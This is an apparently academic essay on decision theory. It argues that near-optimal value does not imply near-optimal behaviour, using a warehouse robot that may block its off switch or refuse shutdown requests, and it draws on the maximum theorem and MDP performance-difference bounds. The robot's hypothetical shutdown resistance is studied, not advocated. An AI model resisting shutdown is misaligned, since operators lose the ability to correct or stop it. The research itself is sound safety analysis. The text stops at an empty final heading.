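# Near-Optimal Value Without Near-Optimal Behavior

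## Optimal value, optimal choice and almost-maximizers

Decision theory studies how an agent, such as a person, a firm or a computer program, chooses among its options. Much of it concerns agents that always take the best option, but actual agents fall somewhat short of that. Falling a little short in value does not always mean acting only a little differently, because an agent can collect almost all the value in a decision problem while doing the opposite of what the best possible agent would do.

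Suppose a robot's only goal is to finish a stock count in a warehouse, and its operators press the off switch halfway through. If the robot blocks the signal, it will certainly finish. If it complies, the operators will send a replacement, which finishes the count 999 times in 1,000. If a finished count is worth 100 and an unfinished one 0, resisting is worth 100 and complying is worth 99.9. A robot that always takes the better option resists every time, so its off switch is useless to the operators. A robot that complies gives up only 0.1% of the value, and the operators can turn it off.

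### Value, policies and the size of ε

The scores 100 and 0 are utilities, numbers that express how desirable an outcome is for the agent. When an option can lead to several outcomes, its value is its expected utility, the average of the outcomes' utilities weighted by how likely the agent thinks each outcome is. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, writes this as EU(a) = Σ Cr(s)·U(s_a), where s runs over the possible states of the world, Cr(s) is the agent's degree of belief in s, and s_a is what happens if the agent does a in that state. For complying, this gives 0.999 × 100 + 0.001 × 0 = 99.9.

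The optimal set, or argmax, contains every option that reaches the best value. Here it contains only resisting. If the replacement never failed, it would contain both options, and even a perfect maximizer could comply. If the replacement never failed and the robot's own battery had a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying, the best value would still be 100, but the optimal set would contain only complying. The maximum theorem describes in general how the best value can hold steady while the best choice changes abruptly.

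An option's value gap is the best obtainable value minus the value of that option, so complying has a gap of 0.1. An option is near-optimal, or ε-optimal, when its gap is at most some small number ε. At ε = 0.1 both of the robot's options are near-optimal, and at ε = 0.05 only resisting is. An exact maximizer is an agent with a gap of zero, and an almost-maximizer is one with a small gap, possibly zero.

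A utility difference of 0.1 is neither small nor large by itself, because utility has no natural unit. This follows from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem about preferences over lotteries (probability distributions on outcomes). Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the theorem's four conditions: the agent can compare any two lotteries; its preferences contain no cycles; they do not reverse abruptly under small changes in probability; and mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not change the preference between them. An agent that meets these conditions chooses as if it were maximizing the expectation of some utility function u, and u is unique only up to replacing it by au + b, with a above zero.

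Multiplying the robot's utilities by 1,000 and adding five million changes none of its choices. Resisting is then worth 5,100,000 and complying 5,099,900. The gap between them grows from 0.1 to 100, but shrinks from 0.1% to about 0.002% of the best value. The gap divided by the range, which is the distance between the best and worst values in the problem, stays at 0.1% (100 out of 100,000). For the agent, giving up 0.1% of the range is exactly as bad as accepting a 0.1% risk of the worst outcome instead of getting the best one for certain.

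Even the share depends on which outcomes the problem includes, so adding a sufficiently bad outcome can make an agent look near-optimal. If we add a burnt-down warehouse with a utility of −9,900, the range becomes 10,000, and the loss from the same act of complying falls to 0.001% of it.

Many of the results on power and shutdown concern agents that act repeatedly. A policy is a rule that gives an action, or probabilities over actions, in every state the agent might be in. The standard setting is a Markov decision process (MDP), which consists of states, actions, rewards and probabilities for moving between states, where the next state depends only on the present state and action. A discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, and the value of a policy is its expected sum of discounted rewards. To turn the warehouse into an MDP, let the reward at each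 step be 1 while the robot counts, 0.999 while the replacement counts and 0 while nobody does. With γ = 0.99, resisting has value 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 100, and complying has value 99.9. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, computes value equivalently by multiplying the discounted visits to each state by that state's reward. A policy that resists with probability p has value 99.9 + 0.1p, so every mixture of resisting and complying, including a coin toss, is within 0.1 of the best.

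### From approximate coherence to predicted behavior

The distinction matters for a well-known argument about what capable artificial agents will do. Its proponents rarely set out every step, but it comes to roughly this:

1. Agents that avoid exploitable or dominated choices (choices that leave them worse off by their own standards, whatever happens) act as if they maximize expected utility.
2. Agents that maximize expected utility tend, for a wide range of goals, to resist shutdown and gather resources.
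3. Real agents, however capable, are only approximately coherent: their choices nearly fit the maximization of some expected utility, without fitting it exactly.
4. So real agents will approximately do the same, and will tend to resist shutdown and gather resources.

Arguments that link avoiding exploitation to maximizing usually rely on examples like the one in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. Someone prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco, and Berkeley to San Jose, and will pay $50 for each taxi ride to the preferred city. After three rides, this person is back in Berkeley and has spent $150. A capable agent, or its developers, would presumably notice such losses and remove their cause. Bales finds that the literature offers arguments of this kind for three of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions but none for continuity, which rules out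 abrupt reversals. An agent that violates continuity may pay a penny to avoid a risk no matter how small the risk becomes, which is odd, but it never accepts a guaranteed loss.

The philosopher Elliott Thornley, writing as EJT in *There are no coherence theorems*, rejects the step more thoroughly. He argues that no theorem shows that an agent must maximize expected utility or else be liable to pursue dominated strategies. In his view, the complete class theorem comes nearest, but it assumes that the agent can compare every pair of options. An agent that cannot compare some options can avoid dominated strategies, he says, by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down.

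*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner et al., 2019) proves a version of the claim about maximizers for optimal policies. Thorstad doubts that such results predict much, because an agent may find power useful and still not pursue it. He notes that money would serve many of his own goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. Even a small competing concern can change the optimal choice. In the warehouse example, resisting is ahead by 0.1, so a robot that also attached a utility of 0.2 to obeying its operators would comply every time while still maximizing perfectly.

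Few people dispute that real agents are at best approximately coherent. Levine calls the assumption of unlimited computation a serious drawback of the classical picture, since exact maximization requires searching exponentially many possible futures. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* (2024) treats near-optimal policies as a model of highly capable goal-directed agents, whatever their architecture. But it considers near-optimality extremely unlikely ever to happen for real-world goals, though it may be achievable in chess and the board game Diplomacy. Katja Grace reconstructs the argument in a post for AI Impacts, with the conclusion that advanced AI will "roughly" maximize expected utility, up to the point where further coherence is no longer worthwhile.

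The final step, from approximate coherence to approximately the same conduct, does not follow. In the premise, "approximately" means that the agent loses little value, while in the conclusion it means that actions are similar. Nothing in the premises connects the two. The warehouse robot is a counterexample to any general connection, since it loses only 0.1% of the value by complying, yet complying is not close to resisting.

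An agent with a small gap can still choose a much worse option, but only rarely. If one option beats the other by d, an agent with a gap of at most ε takes the worse option with probability at most ε/d. If the replacement finishes the count only 60% of the time, d is 40, and a robot with a gap of at most 0.1 complies with a press of the switch with probability at most 1/400. With the reliable replacement, d is 0.1, so the limit is 1 and the robot may do anything. The prediction that an almost-maximizer will resist therefore depends on the size of d, and the argument contains no premise about d.

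Arbital nearly identifies the problem. Its list of possible loopholes ends with an "implicit step": once no one can foresee any particular incoherence in an agent, one should reason about the agent as if it were coherent. The defense offered is that any predictable lapse large enough for humans to care about will also lose the agent enough to be worth removing. But a lapse can matter to humans without losing the agent much. Whether the robot lets itself be switched off matters enormously to its operators but hardly affects the stock count. On Grace's account, an agent stops improving when it would lose more than it gains by continuing, so if working out that resistance is better would lose the robot more than 0.1, it may keep complying.

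A similar point applies to Oliver Habryka's comment under Thornley's post. He objects that a very powerful AI could easily satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions in every situation except for one tiny thing that does not matter, and that this would not affect the core argument for concern. That seems right if the exception is an odd taste in ice cream, but wrong if it concerns the off switch.

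A version of the last step does hold for value. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state, roughly, as the best value an agent can expect from it, averaged over many possible reward functions. In his thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Turner extends a result about power from optimal to ε-optimal policies and describes the situation as "quite simple". It is simple because power is an average of values. If each best value is replaced by one at most ε lower, the average drops by at most a fixed multiple of ε, so a state with a clear lead in power keeps it. This does not settle which action an almost-maximizer takes.

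### Three meanings of "almost a maximizer"

Part of the argument's appeal comes from a phrase that covers three different kinds of agent.

The definition above requires an agent to have a small value gap on the utility function it is supposed to serve, but it doesn't specify how the agent decides. A robot that takes the first option worth more than 99 qualifies, and so does one that always complies out of habit.

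An agent may also exactly maximize a slightly different utility function, as the robot with a small bonus for obedience does. Its choices are perfectly coherent and predictable, but they are the opposite of the best choices for the stated goal. Its loss on that goal is still small because the two utility functions are close. In general, suppose that two utility functions u and v, on a common scale, differ by at most δ for every option. Let a be the best option under u and b the best under v. Then u(b) ≥ v(b) − δ ≥ v(a) − δ ≥ u(a) − 2δ, so the agent that maximizes v loses at most 2δ on u. With an obedience bonus of 0.2, the bound is 0.4 and the actual loss is 0.1.

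The words "slightly different" matter here because, without a limit on how far the substitute may be from the stated utility function, everything is a maximizer of something. Grace discusses a creature that twitches on the ground and counts as a maximizer if its utility function assigns 1 to exactly those twitches and 0 to everything else. Coherence does not provide this limit. As *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) points out, an agent short of computing power might keep to the axioms of rational choice and give up even approximate optimality on its original utility function. A robot that replaced "finish the count" with the easier "finish the first shelf" could be fully coherent and nearly useless at its job.

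Finally, an agent may aim for the right option and sometimes miss. Suppose the robot picks the better option except for a random slip in 1 of every 100 decisions, on average. It then resists 99% of the time, so its behavior is close to the exact maximizer's, but its value may be much lower. If the count took it through 100 aisles, with one decision in each, and any slip ruined the whole count, it would finish with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. An agent that errs rarely can therefore lose much more value than one that deviates often.

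The inference from approximate coherence to approximate resistance works only for fixed-rate mistakes of this kind, and there is little reason to think that capable agents err that way. A common alternative model makes mistakes more likely when they lose less value. It gives each option a probability proportional to e^(βV), where V is the option's value and β sets how strongly the agent favors higher-value options. At β = 1 on the robot's original scale, the robot resists about 52% of the time when the replacement is reliable, and practically always when the replacement finishes only 60% of counts. Levine and Arbital doubt exact maximization because computation is limited, and limited computation points toward errors of this second kind, since an agent gains least from thinking hard about options that are nearly tied.

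## What the maximum theorem says about values and about choices

Claude Berge's maximum theorem, published in 1959, concerns a family of decision problems that differ in a parameter θ, such as a price, a probability or the weight an agent gives to one of its goals. For each θ, the agent has a set of available choices Φ(θ), and each choice x has a value u(x,θ). The theorem describes how the best obtainable value v(θ) and the set of optimal choices S(θ) respond to small changes in θ.

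Cotrina, Fierro and López (2026), in *Sequential Stability of the Value Function and the Solution Mapping*, state the theorem for maximization. Suppose that u is jointly continuous in x and θ, and that Φ(θ) is nonempty and compact for every θ and varies continuously with θ. Then v is continuous, and S(θ) is nonempty, compact and upper hemicontinuous, which is only half of what continuity requires.

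In ordinary space, a set is compact if it is bounded and includes its edges, like the interval from 0 to 1 with both endpoints. Without the edges there may be no best choice, since there is no largest number below 1. *Berge's Maximum Theorem for Noncompact Image Sets* (2013) extends the theorem to choice sets that are not compact. It instead places a compactness condition on the choices that do at least as well as a given level.

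### Hemicontinuity

When a parameter θ determines a set, continuity splits into two properties, upper and lower hemicontinuity, which many authors call upper and lower semicontinuity. A compact set that varies with θ is upper hemicontinuous at θ₀ if, for θ close enough to θ₀, every member of the set at θ lies close to some member of the set at θ₀. It is lower hemicontinuous at θ₀ if, for θ close enough to θ₀, every member of the set at θ₀ lies close to some member of the set at θ. Roughly, upper hemicontinuity means that a small step away from θ₀ adds nothing far from the original set, and lower hemicontinuity means that the step removes nothing.

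Salas (2025), in *Introduction to Bilevel Optimization*, illustrates the difference with two drawings inside a square. The horizontal axis is the parameter, and the vertical slice above each parameter value is the set assigned to it. The first drawing is the bottom and right-hand edges of the square. A step left from the right-hand edge shrinks the slice from a full segment to its bottom point. No new points appear, but the rest of the segment is lost, so the correspondence is upper but not lower hemicontinuous. The second drawing is the filled square without its right-hand edge, except for the bottom corner. A step left from that corner expands the slice from a single point to a full segment, so the correspondence is lower but not upper hemicontinuous.

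The proof of Berge's theorem shows why the best value changes continuously even when the best choice jumps. Suppose θ moves slightly away from θ₀. The choice that was best at θ₀, or one close to it, is still available because Φ is lower hemicontinuous. Its value has hardly changed because u is continuous, so the best value cannot drop by much. The best value cannot jump up either. If clearly better choices existed for θ arbitrarily close to θ₀, compactness and upper hemicontinuity would make some of them converge to a choice available at θ₀, and that choice would be better than the best one there, a contradiction. Similarly, a limit of best choices as θ approaches θ₀ is itself a best choice at θ₀, so the optimal set is upper hemicontinuous. But the argument guarantees only that the old best choice, or one close to it, stays nearly best.

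The theorem needs Φ to be both upper and lower hemicontinuous. Suppose the warehouse replacement finishes only 60% of counts, and the robot can block the off signal at θ = 0 but not at any θ above 0. The best value then falls from 100 to 60 as soon as θ passes 0. The set of available options is still upper hemicontinuous at 0, but losing the option to block means it is not lower hemicontinuous there.

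### A best choice that jumps

The simplest example of a jump in the best choice satisfies all of Berge's assumptions. An agent picks a number x from −1 to 1 and receives θx. The best choice is 1 if θ is positive and −1 if θ is negative, and the best value is |θ| in both cases. At θ = 0 every choice gives 0, so the whole interval is optimal.

The graph of the best value is a continuous V with its point at zero. The graph of the optimal set is a horizontal line at height −1 to the left of zero and at height 1 to the right, joined by a vertical segment at zero. The optimal set is upper hemicontinuous at zero because the best choices on either side approach choices that are optimal at zero. It is not lower hemicontinuous there because a choice such as x = 0 is optimal only at θ = 0.

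At θ = 0.01 the best value is 0.01 and the worst is −0.01, so every x gives a value within 0.02 of the best. An agent that picks −1, the opposite of the best choice, loses only 0.02. Whether that loss is small depends on the range of values it is compared with. If θ can be anywhere from −1 to 1, values in the family run from −1 to 1, and 0.02 is 1% of the range. If the agent only ever faces θ = 0.01, 0.02 is the whole range and −1 is the worst choice. So the example supports a claim about almost-maximizers only where the same utility scale also covers much larger stakes.

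Jumps can also be far more complicated than this one. *Inverse maximum theorems and some consequences* (2022) shows that, under mild conditions, any upper hemicontinuous pattern of choices with compact values is exactly the optimal set of some continuous utility function. When choices and parameters are points in ordinary space, one such utility is minus the distance from (x,θ) to the pattern's graph. This utility is continuous, equals 0 on the graph and is negative everywhere else, so the prescribed choices are exactly the best ones. The best value is then 0 for every θ, however often the best choice jumps.

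### How the near-optimal set changes

Under Berge's assumptions, the set of choices with a value gap strictly below ε is lower hemicontinuous, while the optimal set may not be. Suppose a choice x₀ has a gap below ε at θ₀. The gap, v(θ) − u(x,θ), is continuous because both terms are. If the set of available choices does not change, x₀ still has a gap below ε for every θ close enough to θ₀. If the set does change, lower hemicontinuity of Φ guarantees that there are available choices close to x₀, and their gaps are also below ε. So an almost-maximizer never has to change its behavior abruptly because of a tiny change in the problem, although an exact maximizer sometimes does.

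The strict inequality matters here, and *Approximate solutions of quasiequilibrium problems in Banach spaces* (2015) uses one in the same way. Suppose the gap can be at most 0.1, and the warehouse robot can only resist or comply. Complying has a gap of exactly 0.1, so it qualifies, but it stops qualifying if the replacement becomes even slightly less reliable. Randomizing removes the problem. If the replacement's failure rate rises from 0.1% to 0.101%, complying with probability 0.99 has a gap of 0.09999, which is within the limit. *Pure Exploration with Infinite Answers* (2025) uses this kind of slack to prove lower hemicontinuity for near-equilibrium strategies in games.

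In the θx example, the gap of x for positive θ is θ(1 − x), so x is ε-optimal when x ≥ 1 − ε/θ. With ε = 0.02, the whole interval is near-optimal up to θ = 0.01. The near-optimal choices are those from 0 to 1 at θ = 0.02, from 0.8 to 1 at θ = 0.1, and from 0.98 to 1 at θ = 1. The lower end of the set moves continuously, at a speed of ε/θ². The speed is highest when the end starts to move, where it is 4/ε, or 200 units of x per unit of θ for ε = 0.02. This agrees with a theorem by Rockafellar and Wets, which *Stability and Continuity in Robust Linear and Linear Semi-Infinite Optimization* (2015) quotes. For convex minimization problems, the distance the ε-optimal set moves is at most a constant times the change in the objective function, and the constant grows like 1/ε. The constant has to grow without limit as ε approaches 0, because the optimal set itself can jump.

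The gradual change comes at a price for anyone who has to plan around the agent. Salas studies bilevel problems, in which a leader decides first and a follower then responds by solving a problem of its own. In one of his examples, with the symbols changed to match those above, the leader sets θ and the follower picks x from 0 to 1 to maximize θx. The leader pays |θ| + x, so it wants x to be low. An exact maximizer picks 0 for any negative θ, however close to zero, so the leader can get its cost as close to 0 as it likes. (It cannot reach 0, because at θ = 0 the follower is indifferent and may pick 1.)

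Suppose instead that the follower may pick any x whose value is within ε of the best. At a negative θ it can then pick any x up to ε/|θ|, so a θ very close to zero no longer protects the leader. The leader's worst-case cost is |θ| + ε/|θ| once |θ| is at least ε, and its best choice is |θ| = √ε, at a cost of 2√ε. For ε = 0.01, the follower gives up at most 0.01 of its own value, but the lowest cost the leader can guarantee rises from almost nothing to 0.2.

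### Near-optimality and nearby utility functions

For a single decision with finitely many options, saying that an agent falls slightly short of maximizing a utility function u is nearly equivalent to saying that it exactly maximizes a slightly different function u′.

As in the example of the robot with an obedience bonus, if u′ differs from u by at most δ on every option, an exact maximizer of u′ has a value gap of at most 2δ on u.

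For the converse, take an option a whose value under u is g below the best value v. Let u′(x) = min{u(x) + g/2, v − g/2}, which adds g/2 to every value and then caps the results at v − g/2. No value changes by more than g/2, since even the best option only falls from v to v − g/2. Option a rises from v − g to v − g/2, the highest value under u′. So a maximizes u′, tied with at least one other option, and any further increase in its value would make it the only maximizer.

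A change smaller than g/2 would not make an option with gap g optimal. If u′ differed from u by at most δ < g/2, every maximizer of u′ would have a gap of at most 2δ on u, which is less than g. The construction also makes every other option with a gap of at most g a maximizer of u′. The ε-optimal set for u is therefore exactly the optimal set for one utility function within ε/2 of u. In the warehouse, with g = 0.1, resisting and complying both have value 99.95 under u′.

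An observer who sees the robot comply once therefore cannot tell whether it is a slightly careless maximizer of the stated goal or a perfect maximizer of a slightly different one. A similar ambiguity appears when economists use data on choices at known prices to test whether people maximize expected utility. *Approximate Expected Utility Rationalization* (2021) allows for errors in people's beliefs, their utilities or the prices, and proves that a dataset that fits the theory with errors up to a given size in one of these also fits with errors up to the same size in either of the others.

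The converse is limited because u′ assigns values to options, not to outcomes. Suppose the robot cares only about whether somebody finishes the count, which is certain if it resists and 99.9% likely if it complies. No utility function over those two outcomes that prefers a finished count can make complying the best option, no matter how far it is from the original. A robot that exactly maximizes expected utility and still complies must value something else, such as who finishes the count or whether the operators got their way. So the slightly different goal may need a distinction that the original goal did not contain.

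### When a small loss does force a similar choice

If there are finitely many options and the second-best is worse than the best by more than ε, only the best option is within ε of optimal. This is the case for the warehouse robot at ε = 0.05.

With a continuous range of options there is usually no second-best, because options right next to the best one are almost as good. But if u is continuous, the choice set is compact and x\* is the only optimum, near-optimal choices must lie close to x\* once ε is small enough. For any distance r, the choices at least r away from x\* also form a compact set. If there are any, the best of them is worse than x\* by some positive amount m(r), so an agent whose value gap is smaller than m(r) must choose a point less than r away from x\*.

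Mathematicians call this property Tykhonov well-posedness, after Andrey Tikhonov, who studied it in the early 1960s. As Chen, Hoang and Long (2023) explain in *A New Notion of Tykhonov Well-Posedness for Optimization Problems*, it requires a single optimum, and every sequence of choices whose values approach the best value must converge to that optimum. An equivalent test, the Furi–Vignoli criterion, is that the diameter of the ε-optimal set shrinks to zero as ε does. If the set of choices is not compact, a unique optimum does not guarantee well-posedness. For example, suppose an agent can choose any x ≥ 0 and receives −xe^(−x). The only optimum is x = 0, with value 0, but x = 20 loses only about 0.00000004, and larger choices lose even less.

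Strong concavity gives an explicit bound on how far a near-optimal choice can be from the optimum, which well-posedness alone does not. A function u is strongly concave with constant μ if it curves downward everywhere at least as sharply as −μx²/2. This means that for any choices x and y and any t between 0 and 1, u(tx + (1−t)y) is at least tu(x) + (1−t)u(y) + (μ/2)t(1−t)|x−y|². Let y be the optimum x\*, with value v. The left side cannot exceed v, so t(v − u(x)) ≥ (μ/2)t(1−t)|x−x\*|². Dividing by t and letting t go to 0 gives v − u(x) ≥ (μ/2)|x−x\*|². A choice whose value is within ε of v is therefore at most √(2ε/μ) away from the optimum.

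For μ = 1 and ε = 0.01, the distance from the optimum is at most √0.02, or about 0.14. The function −x²/2 on the interval from −1 to 1 reaches this bound exactly. Its values have a range of 0.5, so an agent that gives up 2% of the range can be 14% of the way from the optimum to the edge of the choice set. Halving the bound requires a loss four times smaller, because the bound is proportional to the square root of the loss.

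For any fixed problem with a continuous utility function and a compact choice set, near-optimal choices approach the optimal set as ε goes to 0, even when there are several optima. The argument with m(r) still works if distance is measured to the nearest optimum. *A Diagnostic Framework for Implementation Risk in Bilevel Decision Problems* (2026) proves a stronger version, that the ε-optimal set is upper hemicontinuous jointly in the parameter and ε. *Dynamics in Near-Potential Games* (2011) similarly shows that all approximate equilibria of a game lie close to exact ones if the approximation is good enough.

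These results concern a limit, and how small ε has to be differs from problem to problem. In the θx example with θ = ε/2, every choice is ε-optimal for any ε. The stakes in that example shrink along with θ, but the same thing happens when the range of values is fixed. Suppose an agent chooses x between −1 and 1 and receives −|x|^k. For every k, the only optimum is x = 0, where the value is 0, and the worst value is −1. With ε = 0.01, an ε-optimal choice can be 0.1 away from the optimum if k = 2, about 0.32 away if k = 4, and about 0.95 away if k = 100. For any ε above 0, a large enough k makes almost the entire interval near-optimal.

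Even if we know that an agent gets 99% of the available value, we can't bound how far its choice is from the best one without knowing something about the shape of the problem. This is a difficulty for arguments that rely on agents becoming better maximizers as they become more capable. Better maximization brings behavior closer to the optimum within each fixed problem, but if more capable agents also face new problems, some of those may be flatter.

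### The envelope theorem

The envelope theorem explains why flatness is so common near smooth optima. Suppose the best choice x\*(θ) changes smoothly with θ and lies in the interior of the choice set. When θ rises a little, the best value changes both because u changes directly and because the agent adjusts its choice. The total rate of change is ∂u/∂θ + (∂u/∂x)·(dx\*/dθ). At an interior optimum ∂u/∂x is zero, since otherwise a small move in one direction would improve the value. The second term is therefore zero, and the best value changes at the same rate as if the agent had kept its choice fixed.

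Let the agent's utility be θx − x²/2, so that the best choice is x = θ and the best value is θ²/2. If θ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the best value rises from 0.125 to 0.18. An agent that stays at x = 0.5 gets 0.175, only 0.005 below the best, although the best choice has moved by 20%. If θ rises only to 0.51, the agent loses 0.00005, so an error ten times smaller causes a loss a hundred times smaller. Economists call such losses second order. Because these losses are so small, economists expect firms and households to leave many small errors uncorrected. The losses can still add up when an agent makes many decisions in a row.

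More generally, a small error near a smooth interior optimum causes a loss of about half the curvature of u times the square of the error. The strong-concavity bound uses this relationship in reverse, to limit the size of the error given the size of the loss.

Optima at the edge of the choice set are often sharper. In the θx example with θ = 1, the best choice is 1, and the slope of u there is 1, not 0, so the loss is proportional to the error. An agent that chooses 0.9 loses 0.1. An agent with a value gap of 0.01 is therefore within 0.01 of the best choice, compared with 0.14 at the smooth optimum with μ = 1. The envelope formula still holds in this example wherever the best value, |θ|, has a slope. That slope is 1 for positive θ and −1 for negative θ, which equals the best choice in each case. At θ = 0, |θ| has a corner and no slope, and the best choice jumps.

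## How far a near-optimal policy can depart from the optimum over time

Most agents make many decisions, so losses that are negligible on their own can add up. But an enormous loss barely lowers a policy's value if it comes late enough or if the situation that leads to it is unlikely. To find out how far a near-optimal policy can stray from the best one, we need a formula for the policy's total value gap in terms of the losses from its individual actions.

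### The performance-difference identity

In an MDP, let V(s) be the best value obtainable from state s, and let Q(s,a) be the value of taking action a in s and acting optimally afterwards. The action gap is g(s,a) = V(s) − Q(s,a). It is zero for a best action and positive for any other. Write V_π(s) for the value that policy π obtains from s. If s₀, s₁, s₂, … and a₀, a₁, a₂, … are the states and actions that come up when the agent follows π, then

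V(s₀) − V_π(s₀) = E[g(s₀,a₀) + γ·g(s₁,a₁) + γ²·g(s₂,a₂) + …].

The value gap of a policy is the expected discounted sum of the action gaps along its own path.

*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) proves the general form of this identity, and the same steps work here. Q(s,a) is the expected immediate reward plus γ times the expected best value from the next state. The action gap at step t is therefore the expectation of V(s_t) − r_t − γV(s_{t+1}), where r_t is the reward at that step. If we multiply each gap by γ^t and sum over all steps, each term −γ^{t+1}V(s_{t+1}) cancels against the positive term from the following step. The sum is then V(s₀) minus the expected discounted rewards, which is V(s₀) − V_π(s₀).

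The result comes from Kakade and Langford's *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002), which *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) credits with one of the first statements of it for discounted problems. Their version compares any two policies using the advantage of an action, which is how much better or worse the agent does by taking that action once and then following a reference policy than by following the reference policy throughout. If the reference policy is optimal, no action has a positive advantage, and each action's advantage is the negative of its action gap.

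The identity does not count any loss twice, because each action gap assumes optimal behavior afterwards and any later error is counted at its own step. An early mistake can also reduce the loss from later ones. The warehouse robot slips in 1 of every 100 decisions, and any slip ruins its count, so its first slip has an action gap of 100 and later slips have gaps of zero. It makes its first slip at decision t with probability 0.99^(t−1) × 0.01. Summing these probabilities over 100 decisions and multiplying by 100 gives a loss of about 63, which fits the 37% chance of finishing. This calculation needs no discounting, and the teaching note *Performance Difference Lemma* gives the version for a fixed number of steps as an exercise.

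### A budget for deviations

The expected discounted loss at step t is the probability that the agent deviates from the best action, times the average loss when it does, times the discount γ^t. For a near-optimal policy, the identity implies that these losses sum to at most ε over all steps.

Suppose γ = 0.99, rewards lie between 0 and 1 per step, and the allowed loss ε is 1. No policy can earn more than 100, so ε is 1% of the range. If each deviation reduces value by 0.01, the agent can deviate at every step forever and lose exactly 0.01 × 100 = 1. For example, a robot that always counts a shelf worth 0.99 when it could have counted one worth 1 never acts optimally, but it still obtains 99% of the optimal value. If each deviation reduces value by 0.1, the agent can deviate in a tenth of its decisions. If each reduces value by 100, the expected discounted number of deviations can be at most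 0.01.

The budget limits the total loss over the whole future, so a small limit on each action's loss is a much weaker condition. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent whose every action has a gap of at most 1 may lose 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 in total, which is all the value available.

### Accepting shutdown with ε = 1

Now suppose that nobody replaces the robot when it shuts down. It earns 1 for every step it works and nothing after a shutdown, which is permanent. It can refuse any shutdown request without penalty. The optimal policy never accepts and obtains 100. Three policies that accept still come within 1 of that.

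The robot refuses every request through step 458, counting from step 0, and always accepts at step 459. The action gap of accepting is 100, because the robot gives up a future worth 100. Discounted to the start, that loss is 100 × 0.99^459, or about 0.99. Accepting at step 458 would lose 1.002, which is too much for the policy to be near-optimal. So a near-optimal policy can be certain to give up its entire remaining future at a known step.

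The same policy's value gap grows when measured from later states. It is just above 1 at step 1, about 50 at step 390, and 100 at step 459. The policy is near-optimal from the start, meaning that its gap measured from the initial state is at most ε, but it is not near-optimal in every state, which would require a gap of at most ε from each state the robot might be in, however late or unlikely.

(b) The operators leave a standing offer to shut the robot down, and after each step's work the robot accepts with probability 0.0001. This policy's value is 1/(1 − 0.99 × 0.9999), or about 99.02. The robot's situation is the same at every step while it runs, so the gap from the optimal value stays at about 0.98, and after shutdown the gap is zero. The policy is therefore near-optimal in every state, but it eventually accepts shutdown with probability 1. The robot works for 10,000 steps on average,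 and the chance that it is still running after 100,000 steps is about 1 in 22,000.

The source of the randomness matters. Suppose instead that the operators send a request with probability 0.0001 after each step, and the robot accepts every one. Its value from the start is still 99.02, but the state just after a request arrives is now separate from the ordinary running state, and accepting there loses 99 in value. The robot is therefore near-optimal from the start but far from optimal when a request arrives, which is the moment that matters to the operators.

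(c) With probability 0.5% a request arrives immediately, and otherwise none ever comes. A robot that accepts every request has an expected loss of 0.005 × 100 = 0.5, which is half of its budget.

More generally, if a single request may come at step t, a robot that always accepts it loses 100 × 0.99^t times the probability that it comes. The largest probability that fits the budget rises quickly with the delay:

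| Step at which the request may come | Loss from accepting, measured from the start | Largest probability of a request that the robot can always accept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 1% |
| 100 | 36.6 | 2.7% |
| 200 | 13.4 | 7.5% |
| 300 | 4.9 | 20% |
| 400 | 1.8 | 56% |
| 459 | 0.99 | 100% |

Near-optimality therefore rules out a pattern of compliance only when the expected discounted loss exceeds ε. In the original warehouse, where a replacement takes over, accepting lowers the value by 0.1 whenever it happens, so ε = 1 rules out no pattern of compliance. If accepting instead lowers the value by 100, a robot that is near-optimal in every state can accept a request it has just received with probability at most 1%. Near-optimality from the start does not impose this limit on a request that is unlikely or far off.

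### Total and average reward without discounting

These examples depend heavily on discounting. If the robot instead has a job of exactly 10,000 steps and values each step equally, the best total is 10,000, and a policy within 1% of it can lose at most 100 on average. The robot can then be certain to shut down only in the last 100 steps. Shutting down halfway through the job would lose 5,000, so the robot could always accept a request at that point only if the chance of receiving one were at most 2%.

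For a job with no end, we can compare policies by their long-run average reward per step. Permanent shutdown at any date brings this average to 0, so policies (a) and (b) now average 0. Policy (c) averages 0.995 and remains within 1% of the best. Delaying a shutdown no longer reduces the loss, and a policy within 1% of the best can have at most a 1% total probability of ever accepting one.

Temporary shutdowns matter less under a long-run average, though. A pause of a million steps doesn't change the average, so even an exactly optimal policy can allow it. With γ = 0.99, the same pause would reduce the discounted return by nearly 100 if it began immediately. If operators switch a robot off for one step in every hundred, it averages 0.99 and is still near-optimal.

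*Adaptive Approximate Policy Iteration* (2020) gives a version of the identity for average reward. It weights each state by the long-run share of time the policy spends there, instead of using the discounted path. This gives the right answer for the robot that its operators keep switching back on. It fails for permanent shutdown, because in the long run the robot spends all its time switched off, where no action can lose anything. The weighted sum of action gaps would be 0, although the robot has lost all its average reward. The proof assumes that a policy's average reward does not depend on the starting state, and permanent shutdown violates that assumption.

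### When complying is the better option

An almost-maximizer may lose up to ε through any deviation, so it may refuse shutdown when accepting is optimal, just as it may accept when refusing is optimal. Suppose the designers try to make a robot obedient by adding a one-time reward for accepting shutdown, worth 100.5 at that moment. Accepting is now worth 0.5 more than working forever. An exact maximizer therefore accepts, but a robot with ε = 1 may refuse every request for as long as it runs.

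A larger reward for obedience limits refusals only under some conditions. Suppose accepting a request is worth 200, refusing it loses 100 of that, and a policy is near-optimal if its expected value is within 1 of the optimum. A robot that is near-optimal in every state then refuses a request that has just arrived at most 1% of the time. But if the request has only a 0.5% chance of arriving, a robot that would always refuse it loses 0.5 on average and is still near-optimal from the start. So designers who find that a robot performs excellently overall have learned little about how it responds to a rare request, even when they have heavily rewarded obedience.

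These calculations therefore offer only weak reassurance. They undermine the prediction that an almost-maximizer will resist shutdown, but they don't support predicting that it won't.

### Does ε shrink as agents become more capable?

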